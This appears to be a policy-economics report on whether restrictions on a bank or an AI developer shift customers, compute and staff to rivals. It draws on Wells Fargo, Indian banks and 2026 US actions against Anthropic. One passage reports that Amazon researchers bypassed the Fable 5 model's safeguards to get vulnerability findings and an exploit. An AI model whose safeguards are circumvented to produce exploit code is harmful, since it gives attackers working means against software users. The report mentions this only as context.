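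Limiting a company's size can also change what it does within the limit. Wells Fargo's risk-weighted assets rose from 64.6 to 65.8 percent of its total assets during 2018, according to Risk.net's *Constrained by Fed cap, RWA density rises at Wells Fargo*, while other large American banks did not become riskier. The Federal Reserve's cap on the bank's size counted a safe government bond and a risky corporate loan equally, so the bank had a reason to choose assets that paid more. The increase was small, and by the end of the cap the percentage was lower than at its peers. A cap on the number of requests an AI developer could serve would give it a similar reason to keep the most profitable ones, whatever their risk.

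Wells Fargo grew quickly once the Fed lifted the cap. It had $2.15 trillion in assets at the end of 2025, and in that year's last quarter it grew faster than the other seven American banks that regulators class as globally important (Risk.net, *Wells Fargo posts fastest assets growth among US G-Sibs*). Loans in its corporate and investment bank rose 14 percent in the three months through December (The Daily Upside, *Freed from Asset Cap, Wells Fargo Ramps up Lending*). By mid-2026, the uninsured share of deposits at its main banking subsidiary had risen 4.5 points in a year, to about 51 percent (EconoMonitor, *Wells Fargo Bank*, 2026). That fits with large corporate depositors coming back, though the figures do not show which banks they came from.

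The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from a single cap, the one on Wells Fargo. Researchers can compare places or banks that were more and less exposed to it, but they cannot average over many such caps to separate its effect from those of the scandal, the pandemic and the rise in interest rates. A second case began in October 2024, when the OCC capped the assets of TD Bank's American retail business at $434 billion over failures to stop money laundering.

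### India's restricted banks

India restricted many banks at different times, which gives researchers a better basis for comparison. Its central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, sorts weak banks into three tiers under its version of prompt corrective action. Before 2017, for example, a bank entered the first tier when its capital ratio fell below 9 percent, the second below 6 percent and the third below 3 percent. As in the American version, the restrictions tighten with each tier, and the Reserve Bank may also restrict a bank's riskier lending.

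The framework achieved little in its early years because banks' accounts made them look healthier than they were. After the 2008 crisis the Reserve Bank let banks set aside less money against loans whose terms they had eased, so a bank could pass off a default as a renegotiated loan. The Reserve Bank withdrew this concession in stages from 2013 and then sent auditors to examine the banks' large loans. The accounts became more reliable, and weak banks began to breach the thresholds.

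Bhamidipati, Kashyap and colleagues, in *Regulatory Credit Supply Shocks, Reallocation, and Real Economic Outcomes*, studied what happened to borrowers between 2013 and 2019. Indian companies must register any loan they back with collateral, usually within 30 days, so the researchers could match every such loan with the borrower's accounts. The restricted banks made nearly 15.6 percent of all bank loans. Because these banks entered the scheme in different quarters, the researchers used a staggered difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in each bank's lending after it entered with the change at banks that were not under the tougher restrictions. Lending at the two groups had moved in parallel before the restrictions began.

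A company in trouble might also borrow less because it has nothing to invest in. To rule this out, the researchers looked at companies that borrowed from several banks. If a company's loans from a restricted bank shrank compared with its loans from other banks, its own demand for credit could not explain the difference.

The restricted banks lent less, and much of the cut fell on high-risk companies, which earned less than twice their interest bill. Some of these were "zombies", insolvent companies that survive because a bank keeps extending their loans. The high-risk companies found little replacement credit from shadow banks or other non-bank lenders. Their sales fell, and they invested less in buildings and in projects already under way.

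Safe companies in industries with many restricted borrowers received relatively more credit, invested more and paid out more in wages, and productivity in those industries improved modestly. Total credit to safe companies that had borrowed from restricted banks showed no statistically significant change. The restrictions thus seem to have reduced how much weak companies could borrow and also moved money and workers from weak companies to strong ones.

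The other banks had room to lend to the risky borrowers who went without loans, but evidently did not want them as customers. If the restricted banks had cut their lending by a tenth, or about 1.6 percent of all bank loans, the other banks would have had to increase their lending by less than 2 percent to replace it.

### When competitors cut back too

Banks outside the scheme also reduced their high-risk lending, and in the industries most affected they lent more to safe companies. Bhamidipati and colleagues suggest that these banks were trying to avoid being restricted next. Shareholders and managers lose dividends, pay and freedom once a bank enters the scheme, so they have a reason to reduce risk before that happens.

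If so, this is leakage in reverse. Suppose the restricted banks cut risky lending by 10 billion rupees and the others, out of caution, cut theirs by 2 billion. The leakage rate is then −0.2, and total risky lending falls by 12 billion, which is more than the restricted banks' own cut.

The same response makes the effect harder to measure. Researchers use unrestricted banks to estimate what would have happened without the restriction. If those banks cut lending too, the gap between the two groups in this example is only 8 billion rupees, and the estimate is too small. Bhamidipati and colleagues therefore treat their figure for the fall in risky lending as a minimum. Ordinary displacement makes the estimate too large. If 3 billion of a 10 billion cut moved to the comparison banks, the gap would be 13 billion, although total lending fell by only 7 billion. Comparing a restricted AI developer's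 sales with a competitor's will have the same problems.

The deterrence explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that restricted banks cut lending. India was changing several rules in those years, and all banks faced the new audits and a new bankruptcy code. Any of these changes could have made an unrestricted bank more careful. Earlier research found that the bankruptcy code had no effect on lending to zombie firms, which makes the code a somewhat less likely explanation. The audits did not reduce such lending by themselves either. Banks more exposed to them lent more to zombie firms, apparently because the banks received no new capital when the audits brought bad news.

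The choice of banks to restrict was not random either, and some unhealthy banks escaped the scheme. The result held up when the researchers used each bank's distance from the thresholds to predict when it should have entered. They also found similar effects when they compared the second and third tiers with the first, whose banks were weak but faced only mild restrictions. But their loan data leave out unsecured loans and informal lenders, so some of the risky borrowers may have got loans that the register does not record.

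### Why the estimates differ

The leakage rate in these cases ranges from below zero to about 1. Only Aiyar and colleagues estimated a rate, so the entries for the American and Indian cases are interpretations of the researchers' findings.

| Restriction | Activity | Response elsewhere | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| British capital requirements, 1998–2007 | Loans to businesses | Foreign branches lent more | About one-third, from branches alone |
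| American stress tests | Loans to small businesses | Small banks gained share | About 1 |
| Wells Fargo cap, 2018–2025 | Large corporate deposits | Regional and other banks took them | Probably close to 1 |
| Indian prompt corrective action, 2013–2019 | Loans to risky companies | Non-banks replaced little, and other banks cut back | About zero or below |

Much of the difference comes from how easily customers could find a substitute. Bank accounts are nearly the same everywhere, but a loan is harder to replace because a new lender has to learn whether the borrower will repay. That is probably why the stress-tested banks, which tended to leave places where they had no branches, lost business to small banks. The British branches were close substitutes for some borrowers but not for others.

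The type of customer matters too. Large banks in both countries cut back on risky borrowers, but total credit held up only in America. This may be because many of the American borrowers were risky but sound, so a small bank that knew them could lend to them at a profit. In India, many could barely pay their interest, and some survived only because their bank preferred not to admit a loss, a motive no new lender would have. Bhamidipati and colleagues contrast their result with two earlier studies, by Irani and co-authors and by Lee and co-authors, in which borrowers replaced bank credit with loans from shadow banks when capital rules tightened.

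Restricted work will mostly move elsewhere if any competent company could profit from it, and mostly stop if it is worth little to anybody else. So a limit on an AI developer's ordinary commercial business should leak a great deal, while a limit on a service that the developer kept going at a loss should leak much less.

The length of a restriction should also matter, though none of these studies tested this directly. The British estimates for restricted banks cover effects over about a year, while the Wells Fargo cap lasted more than seven. Over a longer period, competitors can hire staff and open offices, and customers who first moved one account may move the rest. The law professor Arthur Wilmarth told InvestmentNews in 2020 that one year of the cap would have been somewhat painful, but that after two and a half years it was beginning to look "very draconian." The bank's rapid growth after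 2025 suggests, though, that even a long restriction need not have permanent effects.

Whether a restriction deters other banks from expanding depends on why it was imposed. The Fed punished Wells Fargo for abusing its customers, and Wells Fargo's stock fell by 10 to 15 percent compared with other banks when the action was announced, according to Jeremy Kress, who teaches banking law at the University of Michigan. That gave other banks a reason to review their sales practices but not to stop growing, and JPMorgan Chase added nearly $2 trillion in assets. In India, by contrast, bad loans were among the triggers for restrictions, so a bank that took on the risky borrowers others had dropped would have moved closer to being restricted itself.

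## Do customers switch when one AI developer is restricted?

A company that loses an AI model may find it harder to switch than one that Wells Fargo turned away, which could open much the same account at another bank. The other models may be worse, or the company may have spent months building its software around the one it lost. Two US government actions against Anthropic in 2026 give the first substantial evidence of how AI customers respond when a developer is restricted. On February 27 the government began removing Anthropic's models from its own work. On June 12 it ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone until July 1.

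Both cases resemble natural experiments, in which an outside event affects one company but not its competitors, so researchers can compare them. The comparisons are messy because AI prices were changing, rivals were releasing new models, and the disputes made Anthropic better known, any of which could also have led customers to switch.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Anthropic's terms forbade the Pentagon to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use, and Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit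 Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

The designation applied to buyers. It covered the Pentagon and any contractor that built Claude into the Pentagon's information systems, while Anthropic could go on selling to other customers. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, but a federal appeals panel upheld the designation by two votes to one in September. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

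On the day of Trump's order, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had been the only AI company cleared for classified work until Elon Musk's xAI agreed to terms. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, expected minimal disruption because the department was already adopting other systems, according to MeriTalk. But on March 17 its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start switching from the Anthropic tools then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Michael later explained that the Pentagon could not just turn on a few other models, because connecting a model to a classified system takes far more work than running it on a public cloud (Defense One, 2026).

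A month after the order, the military was still using Claude extensively in the Iran war, according to *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026). On May 1 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to run their models on its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). In mid-June the department wrote on X that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). Hegseth's first deadline for removing all of Anthropic's models was August 27. Two memos from the department's chief information officer moved it to September 2 and then to September 29 (Breaking Defense, 2026).

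The two-thirds figure is the Pentagon's own count, published three days after the June order, while Hegseth was celebrating the break with Anthropic. A "workflow" could be anything from a template for summarizing emails to part of a weapons-planning system, and the Pentagon probably moved the simple ones first. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. The heaviest users had the most to lose, since they had built the most customized workflows and knew Claude's faults best.

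For the work that moved, the leakage rate was presumably close to 1, as the Pentagon intended, since it wanted the same work done by a supplier that would accept its terms. The ban seems to have held less well where no rival had an equivalent product. The Defense Department was reportedly using Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public because it was so good at finding unknown software flaws, and several other agencies had adopted it too (SiliconANGLE (2026)).

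### Why commercial customers stayed

Commercial customers could keep using Claude, although many also sold to the government. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) reports that Microsoft asked a court to suspend the designation, arguing that technology companies would otherwise have to change their products and contracts immediately.

Few customers seem to have left Anthropic. Google and several Fortune 500 companies said they were not changing their arrangements, according to Axios' *Tech companies aren't slowing relationships with Anthropic*. In the same article, Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer of the consulting firm West Monroe, said nobody had expected Claude to become so difficult to remove.

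The best figures on business customers come from Ramp, which handles card and invoice payments for more than 70,000 US businesses and publishes the share of them that paid a given AI company each month. In April, Anthropic's share rose by 3.8 percentage points to 34.4 percent, while OpenAI's fell by 2.9 points to 32.3 percent (Ramp). That put Anthropic ahead for the first time, two months after the government called it a security risk.

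According to VentureBeat, Anthropic was already winning about 70 percent of its contests with OpenAI for first-time business buyers by February, and Trump gave the order on February 27. Anthropic's share of businesses had also more than quadrupled in the year to April. This timing casts doubt on Axios's reading of Ramp's data as a sign that the government had helped Anthropic.

Publicity probably helped Anthropic with consumers. In the week of the dispute, Americans downloaded Claude's phone app more often than ChatGPT's for the first time, as O'Brien reported in *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. But some business customers may have hesitated. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it might lose material revenue because of the government's actions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt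 revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nolan adds that Anthropic warned that customers could delay or cancel purchases, or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Companies include such warnings to cover what could happen, so they are weak evidence that customers actually did these things.

The leakage rate is also easy to misuse here because Anthropic's total business grew. The rate makes sense only for federal work, where the company's sales fell.

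### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying but kept its older models available. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

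Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back the next day with a stricter filter that sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This timeline comes from Anthropic.

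Ramp's figures cover this period, but Ramp changed its method in the edition that reported on May, *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), partly to better capture large companies' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. That edition put Anthropic at 41.0 percent, up 2.5 points from April, which implies 38.5 percent for April under the new method instead of the 34.4 percent first published. About 4 points of the 6.6-point difference between the published April and May figures therefore came from the new method.

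The table uses only the new method. The April figures are calculated from the changes that Ramp reported for May.

| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April | 38.5% | 39.6% |
| May | 41.0% | 39.5% |
| June (Fable 5 off from June 12) | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| July (Fable 5 back from July 1) | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% |

Anthropic gained customers in June, while OpenAI did not. Anthropic grew more slowly than in May, perhaps because of the suspension, but it grew even more slowly in July and August, when Fable 5 was back on sale. By August, Ramp saw new adoption slowing across the market (Ramp, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, 2026).

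This measure would miss a good deal of switching. It counts a business as an Anthropic customer if it paid Anthropic anything that month, so a company that moved half its requests to OpenAI but kept its Claude subscription would look unchanged. It also covers only American businesses, whereas the order was meant to exclude foreigners.

In the month after Fable 5 returned, it made up only 6 percent of the tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) that businesses bought from Anthropic, and 11.4 percent of their spending on Anthropic's models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. If demand in June was similar, the order interrupted about 6 percent of Anthropic's business traffic. Demand may have been higher in June, because Fable 5 returned with a filter that blocked more harmless coding requests and a cap on how much subscribers could use before paying extra. Ramp attributed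 most of the weak demand to price, since Fable 5 cost about twice as much as OpenAI's best model.

Customers who lost Fable 5 could move to Opus 4.8 without a new account or contract. They had had access to Fable 5 for only three days, too short a time to build much around it. OpenAI also could not yet sell its next model, GPT-5.6, to most of them. The government had asked for a limited preview first, so a wide release came only in July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

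Easy switching between Anthropic's models kept customers from moving to rivals, but it also weakened the order. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found them. Even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could write the one exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, a user who dropped back to Opus 4.8 still had the ability that had alarmed the government. The leakage rate does not capture this because it compares one company with others, and this activity stayed within Anthropic.

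### Chinese models on OpenRouter

Developers who want to switch easily often use OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one account. Its traffic is the strongest evidence that the June order sent customers elsewhere. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a commentary drawing on OpenRouter's daily data, concluded that Anthropic had lost customers mainly to the GLM models of the Chinese developer Z.ai.

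| Week in June 2026 | Total traffic (trillions of tokens) | Anthropic | GLM | DeepSeek | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 2.9% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 4.3% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 4.5% |

The timing of GLM's rise does not fit displacement from Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew on the evening of Friday, June 12. Over the next three days, traffic to the GLM model then available fell from about 63 billion tokens a day to between 36 and 50 billion. It should have risen if Fable 5's users had rushed to GLM. Traffic jumped on June 16, when Z.ai announced a new model, GLM-5.2. The commentary places that release one day after the ban, but it came four days after.

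The zeros in the table are also wrong. The commentary's daily figures show that the older GLM model handled traffic throughout early June, which would have given Z.ai between 1 and 2 percent of the market. The weekly figures therefore seem to count only GLM-5.2.

Whether Anthropic lost traffic depends on the starting point. Its weekly traffic fell about 5 percent, from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week of Fable 5's release to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June. But that was still over a fifth more than in the first week, before the release, when Anthropic had 19.1 percent of 24 trillion tokens, or about 4.6 trillion. Some developers who tried the model in its first days would have stopped using it anyway.

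Between the second week and the fourth, GLM's total weekly traffic rose by about 1.9 trillion tokens and Anthropic's fell by about 0.3 trillion. Dividing GLM's gain by Anthropic's loss gives a leakage rate of 6, which is implausibly high. Even if Anthropic would otherwise have kept its 20.7 percent share, it lost only about 1 trillion tokens a week to all its competitors combined, roughly half of GLM's gain. The rest of GLM's growth must have come from other developers' customers or from new demand.

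DeepSeek, which no order restricted, lost 6.8 percentage points of market share during June, while Anthropic lost 1.5. Evidently, a developer on OpenRouter can lose customers that quickly just because a competitor releases a good, cheap model.

Chinese models were gaining share on OpenRouter long before June. Open-weight models from Chinese laboratories went from almost nothing to more than half of the traffic it tracked in the year to mid-April, according to *One year of OpenRouter* (Codesota, 2026). Price was a large part of their appeal. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, while Fable 5 cost $50 (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). Several US AI companies were also replacing flat-rate subscriptions with other pricing plans at the time (Digital Today).

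Token counts exaggerate these shifts because some models use more tokens than others for the same task. According to the commentary, GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens on a task that took GPT-5.5 16,000, so a developer who moved that task to GLM-5.2 would seem to be doing more than twice as much work.

OpenRouter's users are also unusual. Only 5.8 percent of the AI-buying businesses in Ramp's data used platforms like it in June, and 93.2 percent of those also paid Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). Most were adding cheap models to the ones they already used.

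The order may still have helped GLM. Z.ai promoted its new model by pointing out that some frontier models could suddenly become unavailable, and its shares rose more than 30 percent in a day. Some developers probably tried GLM because Fable 5 was gone. The data suggest that these developers were a minority of GLM's new users, but do not show how many kept using it after July 1.

### Italy in 2023 and China in 2024

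At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. Programmers in Italy produced about half as much in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Searches for tools that disguise a user's location rose at the same time, so many Italians seem to have kept using ChatGPT by hiding where they were.

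Users could get around the restriction by disguising their location because OpenAI was still serving the rest of the world. In June 2026 Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off everywhere, so disguising a location would not have restored access.

In the Chinese case, OpenAI itself restricted access, telling developers in China in June 2024 that it would block them from using its models in their own software from July 9. Within days Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu (now Z.ai) offered these developers free tokens and help moving their software. The rivals clearly expected to win customers, but the offers don't show how many developers switched. The developers had no older OpenAI model to fall back on and no prospect of regaining access soon, so they had far more reason to switch than Fable 5's users did two years later.

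### When switching is worth the trouble

These cases make more sense if one treats switching as an investment. A customer pays a cost C once, to connect the new model, retest its software and retrain staff. In return it gains g each week, the difference in value between the rival's model and the best one it can still get from its present supplier. If it expects the restriction to last T weeks, switching pays when

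g × T > C

Suppose moving to a rival takes 40 hours of an engineer's time. If Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as the rival's model, switching might save the customer 2 hours a week, and the restriction would have to last more than 20 weeks to make the move worthwhile. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than 3 weeks. If the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, the customer would have had no other Anthropic model to fall back on. Switching might then save 30 hours a week, and the customer would come out ahead in the second week.

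Restricting one model should therefore cause much less displacement than restricting the whole company. It should also reduce risk less if the company's next-best model can do most of the same things.

Customers decide whether to switch based on how long they expect a restriction to last. On June 12 Anthropic told its users that the order was a misunderstanding and that it was trying to restore access as soon as possible. A company that believed this had good reason to wait. If the Commerce Department had announced a two-year ban, some of the same customers might have left on the first day. Bank customers could see that the cap on Wells Fargo had no end date, which may be one reason so many deposits moved.

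C varies widely. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* calls the cost of switching between OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools minimal, whereas the Pentagon needed months to switch. A programmer can open another coding assistant in minutes, but a classified network needs security work before any new model can run on it. On OpenRouter, C is close to zero, so users switch for even a small gain, and its traffic overstates how readily most businesses would switch.

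The inequality applies only to customers who have a choice. The June order restricted the seller, so each user could wait, go back to an older model or switch to a rival. The February order restricted the buyer, so Pentagon offices had to leave, however expensive or difficult that was. An order like February's eventually moves nearly all the work it covers, if the buyer obeys it, but no one else's. That is why Anthropic could lose one of its most prominent customers and gain thousands of others in the same spring.

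Either kind of order gives customers a reason to lower C before the next one. Michael said the Pentagon would never again depend on a single model. Many businesses already have a second supplier. According to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), 52 percent of Ramp's customers that used Anthropic or OpenAI in the spring used both. A company with working connections to two developers can move its requests in an afternoon, so the next restriction on a single developer will probably leak faster than these two did.

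## Do compute, staff and know-how move to rivals?

A rival that wins a restricted developer's customers gains revenue, but to take over the developer's research it also needs chips, people who know how to use them and the methods the developer has worked out. No regulator has yet halted a developer's training, so the evidence comes from companies that rented chips to competitors, hired their staff or copied their models for ordinary business reasons. Claims about how companies would behave under an order to halt training are inferences from these cases.

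### Who controls the chips

Google, Meta and SpaceX, the owner of Elon Musk's AI lab xAI, have large data centers of their own, and nobody else can use the chips there without their agreement. Anthropic rents nearly all of its computing capacity. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Its suppliers include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, all of which also develop AI. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that its cloud suppliers could put their own computing needs first (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). If an order left Anthropic with chips it could not use, the company renting them out would often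 be a rival.

The contracts determine how quickly the provider could take the chips back. The cloud companies' terms in the table come from Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The notice period comes from SpaceX's filing, as quoted by Willison (2026).

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Runs until | Early exit |
|---|---|---|---|
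| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice from either side, under the terms of May 2026 |

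During a halt, Anthropic would probably have to keep paying the three cloud companies for idle chips. It would want to sublet them, and the cloud companies would want to rent them out a second time. Whichever side the contract allowed to do this would quickly look for a tenant, unless a regulator forbade it. Some AI developers are already renting out capacity they ordered but turned out not to need, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

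If Anthropic stopped renting SpaceX's chips, they would go straight back to a competitor. In November, after reports that Anthropic might stop renting in the second half of 2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back, though he expected the opposite. *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that SpaceX could use the chips for its own model, Grok, or rent them to someone else.

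### How many chips a halt would free

Most of Anthropic's computing goes into research. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.4 billion on computing for customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and new models. The larger figure may be the total for both, because Forlini puts all compute spending in the second quarter at $5.6 billion and spending was rising, which implies a half-year total below $11.2 billion. In that case, research still took three-quarters of the money. If an order stopped all of that research, Claude's customers would have to use four times as much computing to keep the chips busy.

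The restricted developer's own customers might use some of the chips freed from training. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth but grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). It ran so short of chips that it counted use at busy hours more heavily against subscribers' limits (Alderson, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, 2026). A developer in that position would use its idle chips to serve its own customers before it gave any up. An order would probably also let it keep running safety tests and small experiments. So a halt on training that still allowed sales would free fewer chips than the spending figures suggest, and it might even help the restricted developer win customers.

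### Could a rival train on them?

Chips can change users within weeks, and competitors evidently rent them to each other when one has spare capacity and another can pay. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to give Anthropic the whole of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs (the type of chip most developers use to train their models). Axios reported that the capacity would be available within the month. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* reports that Google also rents from SpaceX, on the same 90 days' notice as Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) describes talks between those two companies in July.

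Rented chips are harder to use for training a large model than for answering customers' requests. During a large training run, thousands of chips must exchange partial results at every step, so one slow connection delays them all. SpaceX had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other data centers, according to Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). A customer's request needs only a few chips, which can be almost anywhere. Anthropic planned to use Colossus 1 mainly to answer its subscribers, while SpaceX moved its own training to the newer Colossus 2, as The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* explains.

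A rival could get around the problem in the same way, by moving its customers' requests to the rented chips and using its own best cluster for training. The restricted developer's chips would then free up compute for the rival's training, even though no training ran on them.

A block of chips that Anthropic is giving up shows how much this could be worth. The research firm SemiAnalysis told its clients in November that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, an older Nvidia chip. SpaceX was offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 per chip per hour, according to the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%*. No order forced Anthropic to give them up, but suppose one had, and a rival took them for 90 days. If each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its peak, the rival gets

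50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

The rent comes to $540 million, for more computation than the 10²⁶ operations at which ARI's proposed federal supervision would begin. If the rival already trains on 200,000 similar chips, the rented ones give it a quarter more and cut a 90-day training run to 72 days. Its research as a whole would speed up by less than a quarter, because it would have no more researchers or ideas than before. The speedup would still offset part of any delay the halt was meant to create.

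### When chips are scarce

The 18 days count as leakage only if the rival could not have rented 50,000 chips elsewhere. If every chip in the world is in use, a halt at one developer is almost the only source of extra capacity for the others, so nearly all the compute it frees will speed them up. The halt adds little if chips are going unsold, because a rival that wanted more would already have them.

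The chip rental market shifted from shortage toward surplus during the autumn, though not for every kind of chip. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices by 17 to 21 percent from October 1, according to Scott (2026) in the Foreign Policy Journal. By late November SpaceX had cut the rent on small clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to 钛媒体. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that in the week to November 28 the implied rent on one Blackwell model, the B200, rose 4.7 percent while the rent on the more expensive B300 fell 5.7 percent. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) reported Musk's claim that rents for large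 clusters with fast connections were rising sharply even as smaller systems got cheaper. Musk's company rents out such clusters and gains if tenants believe this, but the claim is consistent with the need for fast connections in training. A halt that emptied one large, well-connected site would therefore help rivals more than the fall in average rents suggests.

The United States has tightened limits on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in foreign data centers, a different kind of restriction that may soon test whether compute moves to rivals. Parekh expects the limits to free chips for Anthropic and OpenAI in the short term. Compute would then move from restricted developers to their unrestricted rivals, which Washington would welcome. The effect will be hard to measure because SpaceX's returned chips are reaching the market at the same time.

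### Researchers and investors

Researchers can leave much faster than a chip contract can end. Many employers use non-compete clauses, which bar people from joining a competitor for some months after they resign. California has refused to enforce nearly all such clauses since the nineteenth century, and since 2024 its ban has explicitly covered contracts signed in other states. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there, so a researcher can resign on Friday and start work at a rival on Monday, though trade-secret law still forbids taking confidential files. In Britain, where courts enforce reasonable non-competes, Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing researchers from joining competitors for up to a year on full pay.

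OpenAI nearly lost most of its staff over a few days in November 2023. After the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, Microsoft offered him a job and told OpenAI's employees that it would have jobs for them too. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman was back in charge within five days, and the mass move never happened.

OpenAI's employees threatened to move to Microsoft to get Altman back, and nobody knows how many would have gone. The threat was believable partly because Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's compute and held a license to its technology, so the team could have continued much the same work there. A rival without such a license could have hired them but would have had to be careful about what they brought.

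Large companies have acquired a start-up's staff and know-how together without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft paid Inflection, reportedly about $650 million, mostly for a license to its models, and hired two of its founders and most of its staff. That August Google made a similar deal with the chatbot company Character.AI, reportedly for about $2.7 billion. The license lets the new employer lawfully use the trade secrets its recruits know. Because the start-up survives as a separate company, the deal may escape the usual merger checks, although Britain's competition regulator reviewed and cleared the Inflection deal. If a restricted developer's owners wanted to recover some money, they could sell its team and methods to a rival this way within weeks. No developer has done so under an order, and both start-ups were far smaller than a leading lab.

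A restriction would weaken a researcher's reasons to stay, starting with pay. Researchers at leading labs get much of their pay in shares that they receive over several years, and they lose any they haven't yet received if they leave. Suppose someone is waiting for shares worth $4 million and a rival offers $3 million to switch. If a halt on training halves the value of the shares, the rival's offer becomes the better one.

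Whether staff leave might depend more on the work itself. A halt on training would leave people who design large training runs with nothing to run, while colleagues who maintain the product would hardly notice it. The first to leave would therefore tend to be the people a rival most needs to continue the work. Loyalty encourages staff to stay, particularly if they think the order unjust or expect it to end soon. The 2026 actions against Anthropic could not show which effect is stronger, because the company was free to go on training.

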